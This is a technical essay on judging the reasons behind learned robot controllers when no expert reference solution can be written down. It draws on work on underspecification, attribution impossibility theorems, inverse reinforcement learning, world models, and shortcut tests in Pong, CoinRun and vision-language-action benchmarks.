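# Judging the reasons of learned robot controllers when no expert solution can be specified

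## The problem of judging a controller without a reference solution

Robotic manipulation is the study of robots that grasp, move and assemble objects. A controller is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Engineers used to write controllers by hand, but many newer ones are neural networks, trained by an algorithm that adjusts the network's numbers until the robot does its task reliably. The trained network is called a policy. It maps what the robot senses, and sometimes a written instruction, to the robot's next action.

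Training rewards a policy for succeeding, however it succeeds. The policy may respond to the features of the scene that matter for the task, or to a cue that happened to accompany success in training and will be missing elsewhere. An engineer can compare the policy's behaviour with a reference solution, an expert's statement of how the task should be done, if there is one. But nobody can supply such a solution for many tasks in which parts press and slide against each other, such as fitting a peg into a tight hole.

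### Learning a manipulation policy

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) describes the usual loop, in which an agent receives a state from its environment, performs an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. The paper's agent controls a small arm that has to move a lever to a target angle. The state consists of eight numbers: three joint angles, the gap between the gripper's fingers, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and desired angles. The action consists of four numbers, of which three move joints and one opens or closes the gripper. The reward is −1 at every step in which the lever is 0.025 radians (about 1.4 degrees) or more from its target, and 0 otherwise.

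Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over time, Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (Remman and Lekkas, 2021), which reports an earlier experiment on the same task, sets γ to 0.98. At that value, an episode in which the lever reaches its target after ten steps and stays there has a return of about −9.1, and one that takes fifty steps has a return of about −31.8. The formula favours speed and accuracy but has no term for how the arm moves the lever. In the later experiment, the arm sometimes pushed the lever with a closed gripper and sometimes grasped it and pulled.

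Writing the reward is itself hard. Remman and Lekkas note that an agent rewarded too rarely learns slowly or not at all, while a reward given too often may dictate the behaviour in advance. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) add in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* that some goals, such as safe driving, cannot be expressed mathematically.

Imitation learning avoids the need to specify a reward. A person demonstrates the task, often by steering the arm remotely or guiding it by hand, and the algorithm fits a policy that reproduces the demonstrated action in each recorded state. *ATG-MoE* (2026), a paper on robotic assembly, recommends the approach for tasks whose behaviour is difficult to script and whose reward is difficult to define, which are largely the tasks that lack a reference solution. But the demonstrations do not identify which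 features of the scene the person was responding to. Habibian and colleagues describe a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned, and note that repeatedly watching the robot reveals only parts of what it has learned.

The largest policies in current use are vision-language-action models (VLAs). At each control step, a VLA takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's own joint or gripper state (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *MANGO*). It encodes all of these in one shared internal representation and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of upcoming actions. Older robots had separate modules for perception, planning and control, and an engineer could at least inspect what passed between them. A VLA gives engineers fewer intermediate outputs to inspect.

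### What a success rate measures

A success rate is the share of trial episodes counted as successes, so it depends on how success is recognised. Benchmarks for VLAs mostly check the final state of a simulated scene. If the instruction is to put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close it, the benchmark checks whether the bowl is in the drawer and the drawer is shut. Valle and colleagues report that in many episodes from their earlier studies, the robot dropped an object beside the cabinet door, the closing door pushed it inside, and the check recorded a success.

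Their remedy is to split an instruction into steps (open, pick, place, close) and check each one in order. This locates failures much better, and it should expose the accident with the door, because the object was not inside when the door began to move. But each check still concerns the state of the world, so a robot that finds the bowl by its shape and one that reaches for the spot where the bowl always stood in training both pass every step.

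An average also hides things that matter to the robot's operator. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists performance on the worst case or object, violations of safety limits, and the separate sub-goals, such as speed and energy use, that a single reward adds together.

In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer but that nobody can know except in trivial cases. Real oracles accept some wrong behaviour, reject some right behaviour, or both. For a manipulation policy, end-state checks are a usable but imperfect oracle for outcomes. The natural oracle for the reasons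 behind an outcome would be a reference solution, which cannot be specified here.

### Why experts often cannot state a solution

Part of the obstacle is that people's tacit knowledge often exceeds what they can make explicit. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, discusses the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "We can know more than we can tell." Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), for example, in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, trained a simulated robot to seat prefabricated windows with 2 mm of clearance on each side. Skilled installers know when to pull a stuck unit back, how far to pivot it and under what contact to push again, and the researchers argue that this knowledge cannot be specified analytically. They observe that formal knowledge systems in construction record what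 to build and where each component goes, but not how a worker frees a jammed one. So they had installers demonstrate the task and take over briefly when the robot approached trouble.

The physics of contact is a separate obstacle because it makes the best motion hard to calculate, and calculation might otherwise make up for a lack of tacit skill. *InsertAnything* (2026) explains that in peg insertion, a small error in the estimated position of the hole can make the peg strike the rim and jam. Continuing to push may only raise the force. Jin and colleagues distinguish binding, where friction spread over the contact stops the motion; wedging, where a tilted part locks itself in place under load; and jamming, where contact on several surfaces persists until the part moves backwards or sideways. The right recovery depends on the history of contact as well as the present position. For planners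 that compute motions from a model, *ContactKernels* (2026) describes the difficulty as nonlinear and nonsmooth dynamics with changing contact modes. Forces can jump whenever a surface touches or separates, and the equations that apply change too.

The models themselves are approximate. Remman and Lekkas call friction "notoriously hard to model" and suspect that errors in the lever's simulated friction and dimensions made their real arm overshoot. *CRISP* (2026) compares physics simulators on inserting a peg of 2.5 cm radius into a hole with a tolerance of 50 to 200 micrometres, and none of them, including its own, strictly prevents solid parts from overlapping. Coarse simulators can also rule out good solutions. According to *Real-IKEA* (2026), their simplified shapes often fill in the gap behind a handle, so a robot cannot hook it and has to rely on a fragile friction grip. The best strategy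 an expert could compute in such a simulator would therefore not necessarily be the best one for the real task.

Even someone who knew the physics well could not single out one method. Jin and colleagues found that the useful combinations of retracting, pivoting and sliding are hard to list as a small set of types. An evaluator who used one sequence as the reference solution would count the others as mistakes.

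Finally, the robot has a different body from the expert. In *What, not how* (Vezzani, Neunert and colleagues, 2020), an experiment at DeepMind used an arm with a two-fingered gripper that could grasp only from above and turn only about the vertical axis. The peg had a star-shaped tip and sometimes lay with the tip turned the wrong way. A person would roll the peg between the fingers, but this arm could not do that while holding it. The arm also had different senses from a person, with three cameras that tracked markers on the peg and a wrist sensor that measured force. Robots that learn by watching people need a complicated translation from human motion to robot action, as *ATG-MoE* notes, and a verbal account of the human method would need one too.

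### Saying what counts as done and saying how to do it

The title of the DeepMind paper names the distinction that makes these tasks trainable, between what the robot should achieve and how. Vezzani and colleagues could specify the goal, the peg inside the hole, and could check it from the hole's fixed position and the cameras' estimate of the peg's pose. They did not specify how to reach it, and in particular included no reward for turning the tip to match the hole.

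The researchers also tried specifying part of the HOW. One version of the reward summed seven terms, for reaching the peg, opening the gripper, grasping, lifting, moving the peg near the hole, aligning it and inserting it. An agent trained on this sum learned to reach the peg and push it close to the hole, but got no further. A second agent practised the same skills as separate goals and was rewarded for its main task only on insertion. It solved the task, turning the peg in ways the designers had not envisaged, such as dropping it until it landed correctly. The two agents differed in learning algorithm as well as reward, so the comparison does not prove that such advice does harm. It does show that a sensible list of sub-skills can omit the one the task depends on, though here the researchers omitted it on purpose.

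Specifying what a controller should achieve is not always easy either. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that system owners often lack a clear picture of what they want to optimise, and that training on one measure tends to reveal others that need protecting. For insertion, the goal is at least clear enough to check automatically, but it is still unclear whether a policy reaches it for reasons that will hold up.

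### Dependence, faithfulness and soundness

In a simplified case, an arm has to insert a peg into a hole in a plate. The hole's position varies along one edge of the plate, and h is its offset from the corner. A mark is printed on the same edge at offset m. In every training scene the mark is level with the hole, so m = h. One policy follows the hole and brings the peg down at h, while another follows the mark and brings it down at m. They make identical movements in training, so they earn the same returns and succeed equally often.

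Nor are these the only candidates. Consider every policy that brings the peg down at

a = w·h + (1 − w)·m,

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Whenever m = h, the result is a = h, whatever w is. Now shift the mark by a distance d while the hole stays put. The peg misses by (1 − w)·d. With 2 mm of clearance on each side, a shift of 10 mm, and no searching on contact, insertion succeeds only if w is at least 0.8. The pure mark-follower fails, but a policy that relies on the mark for a tenth of its aim misses by 1 mm and still gets the peg in.

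Three questions about such a policy are easy to confuse. Dependence is the question of which inputs drive the action, which here means the value of w. Faithfulness is the question of whether an explanation of the policy reports that value correctly. If w = 0, a picture that highlights the hole is unfaithful, and a picture that highlights the mark is faithful, although it depicts a bad policy. Both questions concern the policy alone, and anyone who can run it on chosen inputs, or open it up, can in principle answer them without knowing anything about pegs. (In practice a camera image holds many thousands of values, and no network has a single w to read off.)

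A controller's dependence on certain features is sound if those features affect the outcome, so that the controller still succeeds when everything else changes. We cannot judge this from the network alone, however much access we have to it. We also need to know something about the task, such as that ink has no effect on whether a peg fits into a hole.

Without a reference solution, researchers tend to fall back on intuition, which makes it hard to tell whether a surprising result comes from the policy, the explanation method or the intuition itself. Remman and Lekkas applied SHAP, which scores each input by its contribution to the output, to their policy for moving a lever with a robot arm. As they expected, the lever's current and desired angles scored highest, but the arm's joint angles scored surprisingly low. The policy may have made little use of the joint angles. The scores may also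 have been wrong, because SHAP assumes that the inputs are independent, and a robot's joint angles and gripper position are not. Or the expectation may have been wrong, because the distance from gripper to lever carries much of the same information as the joint angles. Remman and Lekkas found the plots hard to interpret in any way that would raise or lower trust in the policy.

In the follow-up, Remman and colleagues applied two versions of SHAP to the same decisions by one policy. The version that assumed independence gave more weight to the distances, while the version given a rough causal order of the variables gave more to the joint angles. They favoured the causal version partly because it better matched human intuition, since a controller can hardly steer an arm without information on where its joints are. But that intuition is about what a good policy would use. It cannot establish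 which scores describe this policy, because faithful scores for a badly trained policy should look wrong.

### Partial knowledge of the task

An expert who cannot describe the ideal insertion still knows a good deal about it. Barr and colleagues note that a tester without a full specification may still build a partial oracle, which gives verdicts on only some inputs, and that an implicit oracle catches obvious faults, such as crashes, without any specification. Both kinds of oracle have counterparts in manipulation.

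Someone who does not know how to free a jammed peg can still say that the colour of the table, the lighting and the ink on the plate should not affect where the peg goes. An evaluator can test each such statement by changing the variable and checking that the behaviour stays the same. Software testers call rules of this form metamorphic relations.

A task's symmetries imply how a controller's behavior should change when the scene changes. If the plate and everything on it move 3 cm to the left, the peg should come down 3 cm to the left. If the peg is round, turning it about its own axis should not matter. The robot shares these symmetries only roughly because its joints have limits, so a small departure from them is weak evidence of a fault.

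Any strategy must obey physics. Solid parts do not pass through each other, so a policy that succeeds only because the simulator lets them has not solved the task. Any strategy must also follow the causal order of the task, in which joint movements change the gripper's position, which changes the lever's angle. Remman and colleagues stress that such knowledge is often readily available for robots, though their software could not represent it exactly. They had to list the target angle as a cause of other variables, although they knew it influenced none, and the joint angles as a cause of the gripper's opening, although they doubted that link.

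Forbidden outcomes are often the easiest to state. Vezzani and colleagues ended any episode in which the force at the wrist exceeded 15 newtons along a principal axis. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues express the general problem as maximising the return R(π) of a policy π subject to C^k(π) ≤ V_k for each constraint k, where C^k is the accumulated amount of one kind of violation and V_k the amount allowed. They warn that operators often take safety limits for granted and never write them down, and that violations are rare in recorded data.

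All four kinds of knowledge can expose a bad policy, but a policy that passes every available check may still be following a cue that nobody thought to list. The mark-follower, for example, respects the symmetry when the whole plate moves, stays within the force limit wherever the mark and hole agree, and violates no physical law. It can be faulted only for using ink that is irrelevant to the task, and someone has to notice the mark to make that judgement. Even then, whether the fault matters in practice depends on where the robot will work. In a factory where one tool stamps both the hole and the mark, the policy would keep succeeding until someone replaced the tool.

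## What theory says can be inferred from success and from explanations

Suppose the factory replaces its stamping tool, and the new one prints the mark 3 cm from the hole. A peg policy that follows only the hole (w = 1) has no error, one that weighs hole and mark equally (w = 0.5) misses by 1.5 cm, and one that follows only the mark (w = 0) misses by 3 cm. Even with a generous clearance of 0.5 cm, only the first of these three gets the peg in.

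No record of successes under the old tool could have distinguished the policies, because that tool always puts the mark level with the hole. Without variation in the mark's position relative to the hole, a million more episodes would have left w as undetermined as the first ten did. Testing the policies on fresh plates from the same tool would not have helped either.

### Equal success from different policies

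D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. Early case counts depend almost entirely on the growth rate β − 1/D, so many pairs of β and D fit them equally well but give forecasts of the peak that can differ by orders of magnitude.

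The same thing happens in large neural networks. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the standard test poorly predicted its rank on the corrupted images.

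Another of their experiments bears more directly on reasons. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, again varying only random seeds. They then measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women, and correlated the result with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, although all of them scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the rating task. Models that did the task about equally well therefore relied on a gender stereotype to different degrees. The logic does not depend on the type of output, so an engineer who establishes why one robot controller succeeds cannot assume that a retrained copy succeeds for the same reason.

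D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the shortcut improves performance in training. In one medical dataset, doctors had drawn surgical ink around skin lesions they judged cancerous, so a classifier that ignored the ink would have scored worse than one that used it. The peg task would have such a conflict if the camera captured the printed mark sharply but blurred the edge of the hole, because training would then favour policies that use the mark. With underspecification, a high success rate is no evidence about whether a policy uses the shortcut, but with a structural conflict, the most successful policy may be the one that relies on it most.

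### Equal behaviour from different goals

An evaluator might hope to learn more by inferring a controller's goal from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by searching for a reward function that the observed behaviour maximises. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set is always large and includes, for example, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good.

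Less trivial rewards also belong to it. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel except for the starting value, so the ranking of policies does not change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full extent of the ambiguity. Their starting point is an optimal policy that takes every optimal action with some probability. A reward R₂ fits this policy exactly when there is some function Ψ of the state such that

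E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. In other words, one may choose a value for every state freely, set the rewards so that each optimal action earns exactly that value, and let every other action fall short by any amount.

In states that the optimal policy never visits, the behaviour fixes still less. Skalse and colleagues also consider what happens when an engineer infers a reward in one environment and uses it in another, as happens when a robot moves from simulation to the real world. Behaviour constrains only the average reward of an action over the outcomes it can have in training. If pegs never wedge in the simulator, nothing in the behaviour fixes the reward for wedging. The researchers prove that, wherever the two environments respond differently to an action, some reward that fits the training behaviour gives that action any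 expected value one likes in the new environment. (The proof relies on rewards that may depend on the outcome as well as on the action.)

This matters less if the robot never leaves its training conditions, since every reward that fits leads to the same actions there. In the factory with the old tool, "put the peg in the hole" and "put the peg level with the mark" are interchangeable goals. An observer needs behaviour from more than one setting to tell them apart. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch resolve the ambiguity for a class of problems that reward randomness in the policy, using demonstrations of the same goal under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Both results assume that the behaviour is optimal, or noisy in a known way, for some reward. A network fitted to human demonstrations may not satisfy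 that assumption.

### What attribution scores leave undecided

So far the evaluator has only watched the controller. With access to the network, the evaluator can also compute an attribution, a score for each input that is meant to show how much it contributed to the action. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of such scores cannot in general be used to determine whether the peg policy's action would change if the mark moved.

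Their theorem covers methods with two properties, both defined relative to a baseline, a set of reference inputs such as the training scenes. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the current output and the average output over the baseline:

Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one input, each input's score is the score it would get if its term were the whole output. SHAP, which Remman and Lekkas applied to their lever policy, has both properties in its common form. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the current input.

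The two properties together determine the scores for any policy that is a sum of single-input terms. An input's score is the current value of its term minus the term's average value over the baseline. For the rule a = w·h + (1 − w)·m, the mark's score is (1 − w)(m − m̄), where m̄ is the average mark position. Someone who knew the policy had this form could divide the score by m − m̄ and recover w, unless the mark was at its average position.

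Without that knowledge, the scores can be useless. Consider policies of the form

a = h + u(m) − u(h),

where u is any function. They all place the peg perfectly in training, because the two u terms cancel when m = h. Let the hole and mark now be 10 cm from the corner. In half of the training scenes they lay between 7 and 13 cm, spread evenly around 10, and in the other half they lay outside that range. In policy A, u is 0 between 7 and 13 cm and −2 cm outside. In policy B, u is m − 10 between 7 and 13 cm and also −2 cm outside. For both policies, u is 0 in the present scene and averages −1 cm over the training scenes, so the mark's score is +1 cm in both cases. The hole's scores also match. Now shift the mark by 3 cm. Policy A still brings the peg down at the hole, and policy B misses by the full 3 cm.

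Bilodeau and colleagues show that such examples always exist under two assumptions. First, the baseline must include inputs outside the neighbourhood, as the training scenes outside the 7 to 13 cm range do here. Second, the class of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can. Then, for any local behaviour and any number, some model has that behaviour and receives that number as its score.

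Suppose an evaluator uses only the scores to decide whether a policy depends on the mark. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting dependence, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none, each taken for the policy where that chance is lowest. By the theorem, the two cannot add up to more than 1, which a coin toss already achieves with 0.5 for each.

Real training might rarely produce networks as awkward as these, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. To find out what the networks depended on, they varied one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every comparison. Simpler local methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tables but were also close to guessing on images.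 The image tests scored single pixels, so they do not show how well the methods would score whole objects, which someone checking a robot would be more likely to ask about.

The result matters for robots because such scores are often chosen for these same properties. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) derives attributions for reinforcement learning agents from axioms of fair credit. Its efficiency axiom is equivalent to completeness, and another axiom is a form of linearity. The paper also makes clearer what a score describes by separating three things that earlier applications had often conflated: the agent's choice of action, the reward that follows, and the agent's prediction of that reward. But an input's fair share of credit for an action does not measure how the action changes when that input changes.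 Whether the theorem applies to a particular version of these scores depends on how the method fills in the inputs it leaves out.

The theorem does not rule out every method. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly, correctly detects dependence for small enough changes. It would distinguish policy A from policy B, since a small shift of the mark changes only policy B's aim. It would not show that policy A goes wrong once the mark is more than 3 cm away.

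For larger changes, the evaluator can simply run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that n random trials on one input never raise a false alarm and detect real dependence with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the range tested, ε the smallest change in output that matters, and L a limit on how steeply the output can vary. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together. In their worked case, with ten pixels, roughly 20,000 runs give a detection rate above 90%. A camera image has far too many pixels for this, but moving a single named object, such as the mark, takes only a few runs.

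### What general competence implies about a policy

Competence at one task is weak evidence about a policy's reasons, but competence at very many tasks may be stronger evidence. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that writers have used the term "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and models of dynamics. Richens and colleagues define it as an approximation of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. They present their theorem as completing a set of three. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from an environment and a policy, and their procedure derives the environment from a policy and its goals.

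The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, whose probabilities do not change over time and whose state the agent observes fully. The agent receives a goal as an input and acts deterministically. Goals can be sequences of up to n steps, or choices between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve. The policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

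√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the agent masters longer goals or fails less often.

The recovery procedure offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how likely a peg, pushed at a certain tilt, is to slide fully into place. One goal is to open the gripper first and then succeed in at most k of 20 such pushes. The other is to raise the arm first and then succeed in more than k of 20. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. The evaluator repeats the offer with k rising from 0 to 20. If the true chance is 0.7, an optimal agent switches to "at most k" at k = 14, the median number of successes, and 14/20 gives the estimate 0.7. The procedure needs only the agent's choices, not access to the network's internals. Twenty pushes correspond to a goal of 41 steps, and for an agent with δ = 0.1 the formula then guarantees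 an error of at most about 0.11.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the model-recovery method on agents in a random simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not cover a controller trained only to insert pegs, because the controller has no goal input through which to offer such choices. A VLA accepts instructions, but the theorem would apply only if it were competent at contrived ones, including instructions to succeed no more than 13 times in 20. The researchers also prove that an agent that is optimal only for single-step goals need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. That result does not cover a peg-inserting controller either, because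 the controller works over many steps. Neither theorem therefore establishes what it has learned about contact.

Even for general agents, the guarantee is weak for rare events, which matter most in contact tasks. If a jam occurs in one push out of a hundred, the error bound for the agent above is about 0.023, more than twice the jam's probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about jams. The guarantee also assumes full observation, which is unrealistic when the robot's sensors cannot detect friction and small gaps. Richens and colleagues left the case of partial observation open, and a follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to it.

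The theorem has two further limits as evidence about an agent's reasons. It establishes that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The model also covers only states that occur in the agent's environment. If every plate there has its mark level with its hole, an agent could master every goal without encoding which of the two admits the peg. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Comparing the two results, Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

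### Which inferences need an intervention and which need knowledge of the task

To find out what drives an action, an evaluator needs cases in which the candidate inputs vary independently. A few misprinted plates in the training records could provide them, but it is usually easier to create them deliberately. If moving the mark by d moves the peg's aim by Δa, then 1 − w = Δa/d, so a single shift gives the exact weight, whereas a successful insertion sets only a lower limit on w. The test can be run on a computer with edited inputs, without a robot.

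Judging whether a controller's dependence on a feature is sound still takes knowledge of the task, but an evaluator can gain some of that knowledge by experiment. To find out whether an ink mark matters when inserting a peg, the evaluator can move the mark, place the peg at the hole by any available means, and check whether it goes in. The evaluator must be able to recognise success but does not need an expert account of the best method. The experiment is harder to run for features such as tilt or pushing force, because their effects depend on the history of contact and a failed trial may damage the parts.

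The evaluator has to suspect the mark and also judge how far it is likely to move. An evaluator who shifted the mark by up to 3 cm would pass policy A, which misses the hole by 2 cm when the mark is 4 cm away.

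## Proxy tasks where the right reason is known

An evaluator moves the mark only after suspecting that the controller relies on it. Explanation methods are supposed to show evaluators what to suspect, but without a reference solution it is hard to tell whether an explanation is right. One remedy is to try the method first on a proxy task, usually a simpler one, where people already know the right reasons. If the method's explanations are correct there, the evaluator relies on it for the original task.

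An explanation method is harder to check than a scale because knowing the task is not enough. A method that highlighted the hole for every peg-insertion policy would match what we know about the task, but it would be wrong about every policy that follows a mark instead.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on others, alongside a policy on two standard control problems. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land, and the state has eight numbers. The causal model picked out physically meaningful features, and its explanations varied 82% less on average than random ones, which are an easy baseline to beat. Agreement with physics shows that the causal model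 describes the task well, but the policy may still respond to something else.

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) called for benchmarks that allow comparison with a ground truth where possible. For example, they suggested including tasks as simple as CartPole, in which a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests) can represent the optimal policy, and checking that tree-learning methods find it. They also warned against after-the-fact explanations that sound plausible but do not reflect how the agent decides. A proxy task guards against this only if the researcher has independent evidence of what the agent relies on.

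### What agents rely on in Pong

In the video game Pong, each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball, so the ball is clearly the right cue to watch. But Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents which played well relied heavily on the opponent's paddle.

They noticed this in agents of their own design, which choose each move from a list of readable quantities, such as the vertical distance between two objects. For one game state, they traced the tests that led to the agent's move. The tests concerned the distance between the two paddles, and the agent was largely ignoring the ball. They then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. In positions recorded every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames, the correlation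 between the heights of ball and opponent was 0.996. The opponent's paddle played the same part as the mark on the plate, and it may have been a more reliable signal than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

Delfosse and colleagues tested the suspicion by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Before the change, their agents averaged 17.2 and ordinary deep networks 16.4, on a scale from −21 to 21. Human players score 14.6 and random play −20.7. With the opponent hidden, both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play.

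The deep networks' importance maps highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's choice. Here they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect for a good player, who aims the ball past the opponent. The maps correctly included the opponent's paddle, but they did not reveal that the agent could not play without it.

Deleting the opponent from the list of objects that the agents could use ended their reliance on it. The resulting agents scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong and could also play against a hidden opponent. Agents trained instead with an extra reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height did not rely on the opponent either.

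Some of the collapse may have occurred because the networks had never seen a Pong screen with a missing paddle. This is less of a concern for the readable agents, because their decision rules indicated the same dependence before the test. The researchers also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after returning the ball, and they cite both versions as reasons to doubt the maps.

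Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had earlier come to a similar view of such maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They reviewed how researchers used the maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They then turned claims based on the maps into hypotheses and tested them by changing the state of the game. They concluded that the maps are best used to explore an agent's behaviour, not to explain it.

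Delfosse and colleagues describe the shortcut as previously unknown, although Pong is among the most familiar games in the field. Evidently, knowing the right reason for a task did not lead anyone to check whether agents used it. That knowledge became useful once the decision rule was readable, because anyone can see that it is odd for a player to ignore the ball. But an expert might have no idea whether it is odd for an insertion policy to tilt the peg when the sideways force passes some threshold.

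### Agents that learn the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, studied agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it at random, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze likewise went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

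The reward was correct in both games. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the reward itself is at fault, as Delfosse and colleagues point out. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. An engineer can find that fault by examining the reward. Because CoinRun's reward is correct, an engineer has to change the levels to tell whether an agent learned to reach the coin or the end of the level.

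Even then, the success rate needs a suitable comparison. *CoinRun* (2023) reports on an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline that alternated at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%. The researchers think it plausible that the remaining 3.63 points come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from valuing the coin. Langosco and colleagues instead used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent that ignored the coin would run into it anyway. By that estimate, their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it would, even when the training levels always had the coin at the end. So it is unclear whether the coin had no influence on the agents' decisions or a small one.

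More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the more often the coin appeared in random places during training, the less often agents ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level at test. Since this modest break in the link between the coin and the end of the level had a large effect, a small share of misprinted plates might have a similar effect for the mark and the hole. However, this remedy depends on knowing which link to break, as the designer of a game does.

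CoinRun is a useful proxy because a simple behavioural test reveals what an agent pursues. If an explanation method named the coin as the agent's reason for running right, a researcher could use this test to prove the method wrong.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

The shortcuts in Pong and CoinRun were already in the games. Researchers can also build a shortcut into the training data, and then know in advance which cue a policy might misuse. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs such a test on VLAs, using a design from earlier work on shortcut learning.

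The test uses ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation, split into two groups of five. In training, the policy sees the first group only from cameras on the left, at angles of 10 to 25 degrees, and the second only from cameras on the right, at 55 to 70 degrees. The camera angle therefore predicts the task group perfectly. At test, the researchers swap the views, showing the first group at 70 degrees and the second at 10 degrees. The written instruction still names the task.

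They report the success rate at the commanded task under the swapped view and the shortcut degree, which measures how often the policy instead carries out a task that went with that view in training. The second measure is useful because a robot can fail under a new camera angle simply because the scene looks unfamiliar. If it competently performs the wrong task, and the camera angle predicts which one, the failure is much stronger evidence that the policy was using the angle to choose its task.

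Kim and colleagues were testing DILL, a training method meant to prevent shortcuts. They first train two encoders, networks that compress a video clip into a list of numbers. The task encoder learns to give similar numbers to the same clip under different viewpoints, backgrounds or image noise. The domain encoder learns to give similar numbers to different clips that share these conditions. The policy is then trained to predict the task encoder's numbers for the coming frames, with a penalty that discourages its summary of the current scene from carrying the same information as the domain encoder's numbers. The action depends on both the prediction and the summary.

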